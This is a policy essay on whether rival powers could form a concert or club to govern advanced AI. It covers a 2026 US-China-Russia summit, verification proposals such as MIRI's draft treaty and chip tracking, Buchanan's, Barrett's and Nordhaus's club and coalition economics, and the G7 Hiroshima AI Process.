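Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. The meeting was an obvious occasion to announce a concert to manage AI, if the rivals were ready for one. Their declaration, printed in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed themselves to reforming the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, insisted that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, although Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, as Xiong reported in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

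The nuclear point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China, along with those of Britain and France, had already endorsed it in January 2022, according to ThePrint's *Five nuclear-weapon states issue first joint statement on preventing N-war, arms race*. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since, so the shared fear may well be real, but it did not stop Russia from waging a conventional war. A shared fear of runaway AI could have an equally narrow effect.

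Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met separately that day. Global Times reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together to guard against its safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering major military operations. The difference matters because a commander approves an operation once, while the weapons used in it may select hundreds of targets. Centrum.cz notes that the Americans have not explained which they mean, and that China's account of the meeting mentions no military limits. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned any either. The Lima promise covered less, but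 the White House put it in writing immediately.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That opposition is compatible with guardrails agreed by two leaders, and it suggests why a concert might appeal to a president who dislikes universal rules.

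The shared-values objection cannot explain why Trump became more willing to cooperate, because American and Chinese ideas of good government were as far apart in November as in September. Other things had changed or mattered more. KJZZ mentions mounting technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, the talks could end when China catches up, even if neither country's values have changed.

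### Collusion and the Core 5

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, worries more about what such leaders would agree on than about whether they can agree. In *The Rise and Fall of Great-Power Competition*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, she argues that Trump wants great-power collusion, with a concert of strong leaders imposing their idea of order on everyone else. Her precedent is the Concert of Europe, whose conservative members helped to crush liberal and national movements, a task their shared values made easier.

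Goddard's argument gained some support in Shenzhen. The three leaders could not agree on a sentence about AI, but they readily agreed that international courts should respect the immunity of state officials. Xi asked the others to respect each country's social system and not to challenge one another's red lines. This is the kind of shared idea of legitimate order that Kissinger described in 1957, and it mostly protects the leaders themselves. However, fears of a carve-up have so far proved exaggerated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), the council's president, Michael Froman, observes that the three did not bargain away Ukraine or Taiwan. On the same trip, Trump met the leaders of Australia, India and Japan, and their governments agreed to secure supplies of critical minerals, so he does not appear to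 have settled on managing the world with Beijing and Moscow.

Collusion over AI would probably begin with a reasonable agreement. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Almost everyone would benefit from that. But if the two governments alone decide who counts as a rogue actor, they can use the same protocol against foreign competitors or exiled dissidents, who would have nowhere to appeal.

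In December 2025 Defense One's *'Make Europe Great Again' and more from a longer version* (2025) described an unpublished text of the US National Security Strategy that proposed a more formal concert, a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. These are the six members on Haass and Kupchan's list without the European Union. The five would hold regular summits on particular themes, like the G7 but without its requirement that members be wealthy democracies. The first topic would have been Middle East security, and Defense One reported nothing about AI. The White House denied that any version of the strategy existed apart from the published one. Unless someone publishes the longer text, the Core 5 is best treated as an idea that may have circulated among officials, and it is not evidence that the other four governments would have accepted.

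### How far rivals have been willing to go

Between Bletchley and Shenzhen, the United States and China identified common dangers, promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and agreed to warn each other of accidents. These steps show that rivals without shared values can manage some things together, but none required either country to give up a capability it wanted. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks this is because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.

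The American and Chinese armed forces show that rivals can go somewhat further than an undefined hotline. In November 2026 officers from both sides met in Shanghai to review how well they had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for the next year's meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel with written rules and a yearly review would be a real improvement, and neither government would have to approve of the other. But either government could easily suspend it. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and an AI channel that depends on the trade negotiations could likewise be suspended in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

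## What members would promise and how they would check it

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to exchange warnings about AI accidents, which is close to the least that members of a concert or club could promise one another. Members could also test models together, license developers at home, cap the scale of training, or stop making AI more capable. Stronger promises require a member to give up more and to let the other members see more of what happens inside its laboratories and data centres.

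### Information, tests and licences

A government that promises to share information gives up little besides some secrecy, but the other members can hardly check whether it keeps the promise. They will learn of an incident it concealed only if the effects reach their own networks or somebody leaks it.

Common testing is a bigger commitment, because developers must let officials examine their models and governments must accept methods that foreigners helped to design. Members need to see that everyone runs the same tests on the same version of a model. A network of government institutes, founded in 2024, works on this. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The British government's AI Security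 Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members, but not China.

So far the network has mostly compared methods. In one exercise, the institutes measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In another, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). UK AISI's list of participants in the agent exercise does not include the United States, home to most frontier developers.

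The American and British institutes have also jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Members can therefore examine a model before its release if the developer cooperates, but they cannot certify that it is safe, as the British institute itself has said. Changing the wording of a test question can greatly change a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm.

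Under a licensing agreement, each government would promise that no company on its territory trains a model above a certain size without a licence. Other members would need to know which companies train large models and whether its regulator ever refuses a licence. Cloud providers could report how much compute each customer uses and turn away customers without a licence. The regulator's strictness is harder to observe. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal in which an international organisation would certify governments, which would then regulate their own companies.

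### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a stronger agreement, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Its duties would begin when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. They give no figure for this threshold and would let national AI safety institutes choose and revise it. The thresholds in the other proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

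A developer above the threshold would undergo three kinds of audit. Public institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Security auditors would check whether an intruder could steal it. Governance auditors would examine the company's emergency procedures and the attitudes of its staff, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

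A government may find this easier to accept than a fixed cap, because it would not have to stop anything until auditors found a danger. But the treaty depends heavily on who makes that finding. Institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so other institutes would have to accept their results. Britain might accept an American institute's finding that an American model is safe, but China probably would not. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain whose judgement prevails when institutes disagree. A government that wanted to continue could also usually dispute a test result, because a model that answers difficult questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon.

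### The MIRI draft

A cap on training would apply whether or not auditors found a danger. Each member would give up every system above the cap, and the others would need to know where its chips are and what they are used for. Developers can also improve AI without more compute, so a halt requires members to restrict research and monitor researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025, contains all of these measures. The text is strict because the four believe that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone.

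Developers could train models freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

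Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Governments would update a register of their chips every 90 days, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and be stationed in some organisations. MIRI's researchers estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They concede that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be much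 harder to notice.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit others, and each council member would have a veto. A government that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI's researchers borrowed the idea of inspections on request, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

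A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites. As a last resort, the draft would allow a member to sabotage or bomb data centres if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such a text and suggest starting with transparency measures.

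### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined whether inspectors could enforce such limits if governments agreed to them. They think inspectors could keep track of new chips because there are few places to watch: TSMC, the three makers of specialised memory, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. They also expect inspectors could control the chips at known sites. Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would help show what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. MIRI's researchers add that slow connections between chips would let people use existing models but prevent large-scale training. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off.

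Hidden chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites but often miss small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

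Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the cap. MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap MIRI proposes. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters and to a cap of 10²⁷ operations, the highest among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Real training would take somewhat longer, because large clusters lose some time to communication between chips.

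| Size of hidden cluster | Visibility to satellites | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | None to speak of | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Poor | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Good, unless deliberately hidden | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very good, and difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

A developer with a single container of chips could break MIRI's ceiling in four months, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches by each country's own police to enforce it. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce, because a developer would need a very large site to break it within a year. But it would permit training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's researchers consider prudent. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI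 Development* that developers might also divide a large run among several small sites, a risk that grows as methods of distributed training improve.

### Why a fixed threshold loses its force

Progress in algorithms makes any fixed threshold less useful each year. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, if a model just capable enough to worry governments takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10²³ in a year and about 1.2 × 10²² in four years.

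The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the draft's ceiling. In four years, the same 16 chips could produce the worrying model in nine days. To keep the task as slow as it is today, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to about five chips after one year and less than one chip after three.

Most proposals let the members revise the threshold regularly. But every reduction brings more owners under inspection and makes it easier for violators to hide. This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as compute. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress. A limit on training also misses the improvements developers get by letting a finished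 model compute for longer before it answers.

### The checks that exist today

Nvidia has the closest thing to a working system for tracking chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist cloud providers outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, which confirms the identity and location of Nvidia chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. The system covers just over 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of Epoch AI's total count. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for breaking the rules, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

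The US Congress may make tracking compulsory. In March 2026 a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks and make chipmakers report suspected smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It had not become law by early December, when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners can fake a chip's location and that smugglers already hide behind intermediaries. He adds that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one.

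Chips do not yet have reliable built-in mechanisms that would reveal how their owners use them. In 2025, MIRI's researchers expected these to take two to five more years to develop. The American measures would also do little for a concert, because they help Washington track exported chips without letting Beijing monitor chips in the United States.

### Why rivals may refuse checks that allies accept

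Officials who examine an American model may learn valuable secrets. The United States has little reason to fear what British officials would do with them, but Chinese inspectors could use them to help China's developers catch up. A government that feared war would see a register of data centres as a list of targets, though MIRI's researchers count it as an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips gathered in known places. Rivals may also distrust remote checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had hidden features for tracking them or shutting them down.

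Supporters of verification reply that rivals have accepted inspectors before, while limiting what the inspectors could see. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray trucks leaving former missile factories, but they did not enter the factories. Meters on a data centre's power and network cables would likewise reveal less than an inspector inside the building. Researchers are also working on cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove what it had trained without revealing the model. For now, however, MIRI's researchers think robust checks would need inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

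Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. MIRI's researchers doubt that the US or Chinese government would rely on anyone else's findings, so they propose sending inspectors from both countries and giving both governments all the information collected. Neutral inspectors would be less likely to pass secrets to a rival, but the rival would find it harder to trust their reports.

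Military data centres are the hardest to check. MIRI's draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, but other members might consider this unfair, and a government that wanted to cheat would have an obvious place to do it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, so their confidence that inspectors could control the chips at known sites assumes that both governments would let the inspectors in.

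## Why a state would join: club goods, penalties and free-riding

A government that admits inspectors and slows its own developers bears the whole burden, while much of the added safety goes to people in other countries. It would do better still if everyone else took these precautions and it did not, which economists call free-riding. One remedy is to attach some other benefit to membership, and most plans for an AI club use advanced chips for this.

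### Buchanan's theory of clubs

The economist James Buchanan asked in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) how many people should share a good. A pair of shoes is most useful to a single owner, while a purely public good can serve any number of people because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Buchanan was interested in goods between these extremes, such as a swimming pool.

If a pool costs $10,000 a year to run, ten members would pay $1,000 each. A hundred would pay $100 each, but they would get in one another's way. A member wants the club to grow until the saving on dues from one more person equals the nuisance of extra crowding. Buchanan wrote this condition as u_N/u_r = f_N/f_r. The left side is the money value a member puts on having one more person in the club, and the right side is the resulting change in what membership costs. Both are normally negative. The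 educational series Essential Scholars (2023) explains that he worked out the best pool size and the best membership size together because a bigger pool has room for more swimmers.

*James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021) defines a club good as one that members can use without depriving each other and that can be denied to outsiders. Advanced chips do not meet the first condition, because a chip that goes to Poland cannot go to India. While chips are scarce, each new member leaves fewer for the rest, so existing members may want a smaller club than safety requires. For safety, the club should include every country that could host a frontier training run.

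Buchanan also thought that small groups cooperate more readily than large ones. According to Marciano, he argued that people in a small group adjust to one another because each expects to influence the rest. In a large group, each person treats the others' behaviour as fixed and refuses to contribute, even though all would be better off if everyone did. This argument supports starting an AI club with a few states. Buchanan added that his theory does not apply to people who join a club for the company. It would also leave out the motive of a state that joined an AI club mainly to please Washington.

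### Why large voluntary coalitions achieve little

There is no world government to force states to keep a treaty, so a coalition lasts only if staying suits its members. Economists call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a study of pollution treaties, assumes that each country treats the others' membership decisions as fixed when making its own.

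*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to examine such coalitions. The first jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders. In the second, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only with punishments they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than the countries would by acting separately.

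A simple example with identical countries shows why. Suppose each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, itself included, and that cutting x units costs x²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. A coalition of m countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each cuts m units. Together they cut m² units, so each member gains m² at a cost of m²/2, for a net gain of m²/2. If one leaves, the remaining members cut a total of (m − 1)² units. The country that left cuts one unit and has a net gain of (m − 1)² + ½.

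| Countries in the coalition | Each member's gain if it stays | Its gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The table omits cuts by countries that never joined, since these are the same whether a member stays or leaves. A pair is stable, and a member of a group of three does equally well by staying or leaving. In any larger group, each member does better by leaving. In a world of ten countries, each gets 50 when all cooperate and 9.5 when none do, yet the full coalition still falls apart because a single country can get 81.5 by leaving.

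Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reaches the same result from similar assumptions and calls it the "small coalition paradox". Stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

The paradox is less discouraging for AI, because a stable agreement between the United States and China alone could cover nearly all frontier training, whereas two of ten equal polluters produce only a fifth of the world's emissions. Most other states could free-ride without doing much harm, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. The exception would be a state that invited developers to move there to escape the rules. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls such a state a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax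 haven.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would overcome free-riding by penalising countries that stay out. Members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. He tried 44 combinations of carbon price ($12.50, $25, $50 or $100 per ton of carbon dioxide) and tariff (0% to 10%). In 38 of them, he found a coalition that no region or group of regions would gain by changing.

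In one of his examples, the other high-income countries have already joined a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join them. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because it would spend $0.3 billion on cutting emissions instead of $11.9 billion and still enjoy most of the benefit of other countries' cuts. With a 4% tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stayed out, and would gain $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders if it joined. Joining would then be worth $44.1 billion a year more than staying out.

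When Nordhaus set the tariff at zero, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, and slightly higher tariffs brought in everyone. At $50, two regions stayed out even with a 6% tariff. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not attract all the regions. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target did, because most regions preferred to pay the penalty. The penalty was also smaller because there were fewer members to charge it.

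Regions for which joining was expensive stayed out most often. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is highly carbon-intensive, in 45%. Nordhaus also modelled a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with no penalty for leaving. It collapsed every time. This matches what happened to the treaty, but he already knew that outcome when he built the model.

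Nordhaus's results for a carbon price of $100 a ton are the most relevant to AI, because a given penalty can keep states to a commitment only if complying doesn't cost them too much. States might report AI accidents in return for a small benefit, but they would need a very large one to accept a cap on training as strict as the one MIRI proposes. If members set stricter rules without offering more benefits, they could end up with a smaller club and less safety.

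The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would prevent retaliation by amending international trade law, and warns that the plan could damage the trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation, but cautions that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A penalty can persuade a state to join only if the state believes that members would impose it.

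### What an AI club could withhold

Nordhaus wrote that a successful club can exclude or penalise non-members at relatively low cost to its members. The benefits an AI club might offer differ considerably in how much it would cost members to withhold them from non-members, and also in whether the club could take them back from a state that left.

| Benefit | Can the club refuse it to outsiders? | Can it take it back? | What refusing costs the club |
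|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly, despite smuggling and rival makers | No, but chips become outdated | Lost sales |
| Cloud compute | Yes, if providers know their customers | Yes, at once | Lost rent |
| Access to models | Yes, except open-weight models | Yes, at once | Lost fees |
| Safety knowledge | Only while it stays secret | No | More dangerous outsiders |
| Shared revenue | Yes | Future payments only | Nothing |

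Chips are the usual choice because so few states control their supply. Belfield argues they are also hard to stockpile. A country that stops receiving new ones cannot compete at the frontier for long, so the club keeps some influence after delivery. In September 2024 he thought smuggling was limited and China was years if not decades away from making such chips itself. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, so he probably underestimated smuggling.

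Refusing to sell chips also hurts the country that refuses. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment warned that overly strict export controls would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets, worsen the trade balance and endanger the American lead in AI. But it expected that lifting most controls on countries other than China would let large-scale smuggling continue. It recommended dividing countries into tiers and using chips to strike deals with states that have not sided with either Washington or Beijing.

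Cloud compute and access to models are easier to control, because a company can cut off a customer on the same day. This also makes them less attractive, since a government that runs its hospitals on a foreign model has to worry about what would happen if the supplier withdrew it. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build their own AI for this reason. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, instead advises the United States to offer such countries valuable AI applications, which would reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own. That may work for a state that mainly wants better public services, but not for one that wants to be independent.

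Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, weaken the offer further. Once a developer has published a model, no club can withhold it. Outsiders still need chips to run it, and the club's best models may be better, but the value of membership is only the difference between those models and the published ones.

Club members would harm themselves by withholding most safety knowledge. If they find a way to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, they want every developer to use it, especially developers outside the club. Some findings should stay secret because they would help attackers, but a club should probably publish the rest.

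Shared revenue is the easiest benefit to withhold from non-members, but perhaps the hardest for members to agree on. Nordhaus illustrates this with a coalition of three that has 300 units to divide by majority vote. An equal split gives each member 100, but two members can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on indefinitely. Nordhaus therefore excluded payments between members from his model, although he would exempt poor countries from the club's obligations. An AI club could write a revenue-sharing formula into its founding agreement, but the formula would help only if a majority could not change it later.

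### Three designs for an AI club

In Belfield's design, called the Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would check whether each state regulates frontier AI adequately. Only states that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. He takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits what nuclear material can be exported to states that do not accept international safeguards. Only a few places that make the chips or the equipment for them would need to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could begin with a register of chips based on reports from only six companies, then introduce audits and on-chip security features, and only after that withhold chips from non-participating states.

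Belfield thinks producer states would take part because they share a concern about China, value their alliance with the United States, and do not want a compute haven to undercut their own rules. He acknowledges that other states might find the agreement arrogant. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, could resent having to pass an inspection to get them. He also argues that the agreement is not hostile to China, since it would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. But he thinks the agency would more likely include only American allies and not China, and a country is unlikely to accept certification from a body its rivals run.

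*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives states more reasons to join. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and prevent outsiders from undermining the agreement. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they produce more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and models.

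The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation. They could include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local staff, or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving states to lead in deciding which benefits would be attractive, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a state might accept chips and a model's trained parameters, then leave the agreement and keep both. It is safer for the club to provide services that it can stop. The club would also need funding, and O'Keefe notes that arms control agreements have often struggled to get it.

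In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and others (2023) put more weight on trade. They propose an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggests a training threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Certified states would refuse to import goods from uncertified states if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification, so that no member profits by trading with outsiders.

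Closing markets would put pressure on a state that makes its own chips but wants customers abroad, a description that fits China better than most countries. Deciding which goods count would be difficult. Nordhaus considered tariffs based on the carbon content of each product and found them complicated and not very effective. For example, such a tariff would not cover the emissions of American coal-fired power stations, because hardly any American electricity is exported. Tracing AI through a supply chain would be at least as hard, since companies use it in design, accounting and customer service. If members interpreted the rule broadly, it would stop most trade with outsiders, and few states would believe that members would enforce it. A uniform tariff like Nordhaus's would be easier to apply and probably more credible.

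### A worked example

A state should join if the benefits it can get only as a member exceed the cost of complying with the rules. Suppose compliance would cost a mid-sized state 5 units. Membership would bring it 1 unit of extra safety and a club good worth 3, such as a supply of advanced chips, and would spare it a penalty of 2. These benefits total 6, which is more than 5, so the state should join.

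The figure for safety is low because the state can free-ride. If the club's work is worth 10 to this state when it takes part and 9 when it does not, joining gains it only 1. Greater fear of AI would not necessarily change its decision, because joining adds little to its safety if its own developers and data centres contribute almost nothing to the danger.

Another supplier, perhaps China, might now offer the same state chips worth 2 without asking for any safety rules. This improves the state's outside option, which is what it can get without joining. The club's chips are still worth 3, but that is only 1 more than the alternative. The benefits of joining fall to 4, and the state stays out. In this example, any substitute worth more than 1 is enough to keep the state out, so the rival's chips do not have to be as good as the club's.

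The club could win the state back by raising the penalty above 3, bringing the cost of compliance below 4, or making the club good worth more than 4. Simpler inspections might reduce the cost without making anyone less safe. Weaker rules would also reduce it, but then the state's membership would achieve less.

Even without a rival supplier, a state that joined for chips might not stay. Suppose the club delivers all the chips at once, and a state that leaves keeps two-thirds of their value. Leaving would then lose it only 1 unit of the club good. Staying would bring benefits of 4 and burdens of 5, so the state would leave. Renting it cloud compute, or delivering the chips a few at a time, would give it a continuing reason to comply.

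### Where the climate analogy fails

Nordhaus's tariffs work largely because members profit from them. In his American example, the 4% tariff raises the benefit of joining by $52.3 billion a year, and about 70% of that comes from charging the tariff to others. An AI club that refuses to sell chips loses money instead. Its chipmakers will lobby for exceptions, and each exception makes the threat to the remaining outsiders less believable. Withholding chips is closer to the European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which Nordhaus contrasts with his tariffs and which also hurt European consumers.

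Withholding chips works better than a tariff in one respect, because it protects the club even if the outsider never joins. A country that pays a carbon tariff can go on polluting as much as before, whereas a country without chips cannot train frontier models. But a club that rewards members with chips also increases the number of places where a dangerous model could be trained, so it has to inspect more as it grows.

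In Nordhaus's model, each extra ton of carbon does about the same harm, so a club with most of the world's emitters achieves most of the benefit. But one developer outside an AI club might cause a catastrophe by itself, in which case a club that covered 90% of compute could still fail. Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds, which he thought would raise different problems. If several groups of countries could each prevent the disaster, a coalition might survive one country leaving but not several countries leaving and joining at once.

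Nobody can yet calculate a suitable penalty for AI. Nordhaus estimated that if the United States stayed out of a club with a $25 carbon price, it would do $16 billion of damage a year to other countries, and that a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion, so the penalty was roughly in proportion to the harm. No comparable estimate exists for an unlicensed training run. A carbon price also lets countries negotiate over a single number, while an AI agreement has to settle tests, security, licences and inspections separately.

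The most serious difference is rivalry. A country that ignores an AI agreement might become able to dominate the countries that comply, whereas one that ignores a climate treaty usually just saves money. How much a state loses by complying with an AI agreement therefore depends on who else joins. In the worked example, the state with a second supplier stays out because it would gain 4 and lose 5. If its main rival also slowed down, it might lose only 2, and it would join without a better offer from the club. The rival may be making the same calculation. Both could then stay out even though each would prefer that both join, and each would need good evidence that the other was about to join more than it would need a better offer.

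## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Since 2023 the G7 has run the Hiroshima AI Process, which asks companies that develop advanced AI to follow a common code of conduct and publish reports on how they do so. It is much milder than the clubs that Belfield, O'Keefe and Trager designed, none of which has been created. The seven governments behind it are democracies and long-standing allies, so the process also shows how far states get when they broadly agree on how people should be governed.

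### From a summit to a questionnaire

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to develop a common approach to advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the process. On 30 October the leaders issued 11 guiding principles for developers and a code of conduct with 11 matching actions. These include identifying risks throughout a system's life, looking for vulnerabilities after release, sharing information, protecting systems from intruders, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and investing in safety research. The code does not specify a capability level at which a developer should stop.

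The G7 agreed on all this in just over five months, which fits Naím's case for small groups. But the governments had chosen an easy subject, because the code is voluntary and applies to companies, and no government promised to change its laws or limit its own use of AI.

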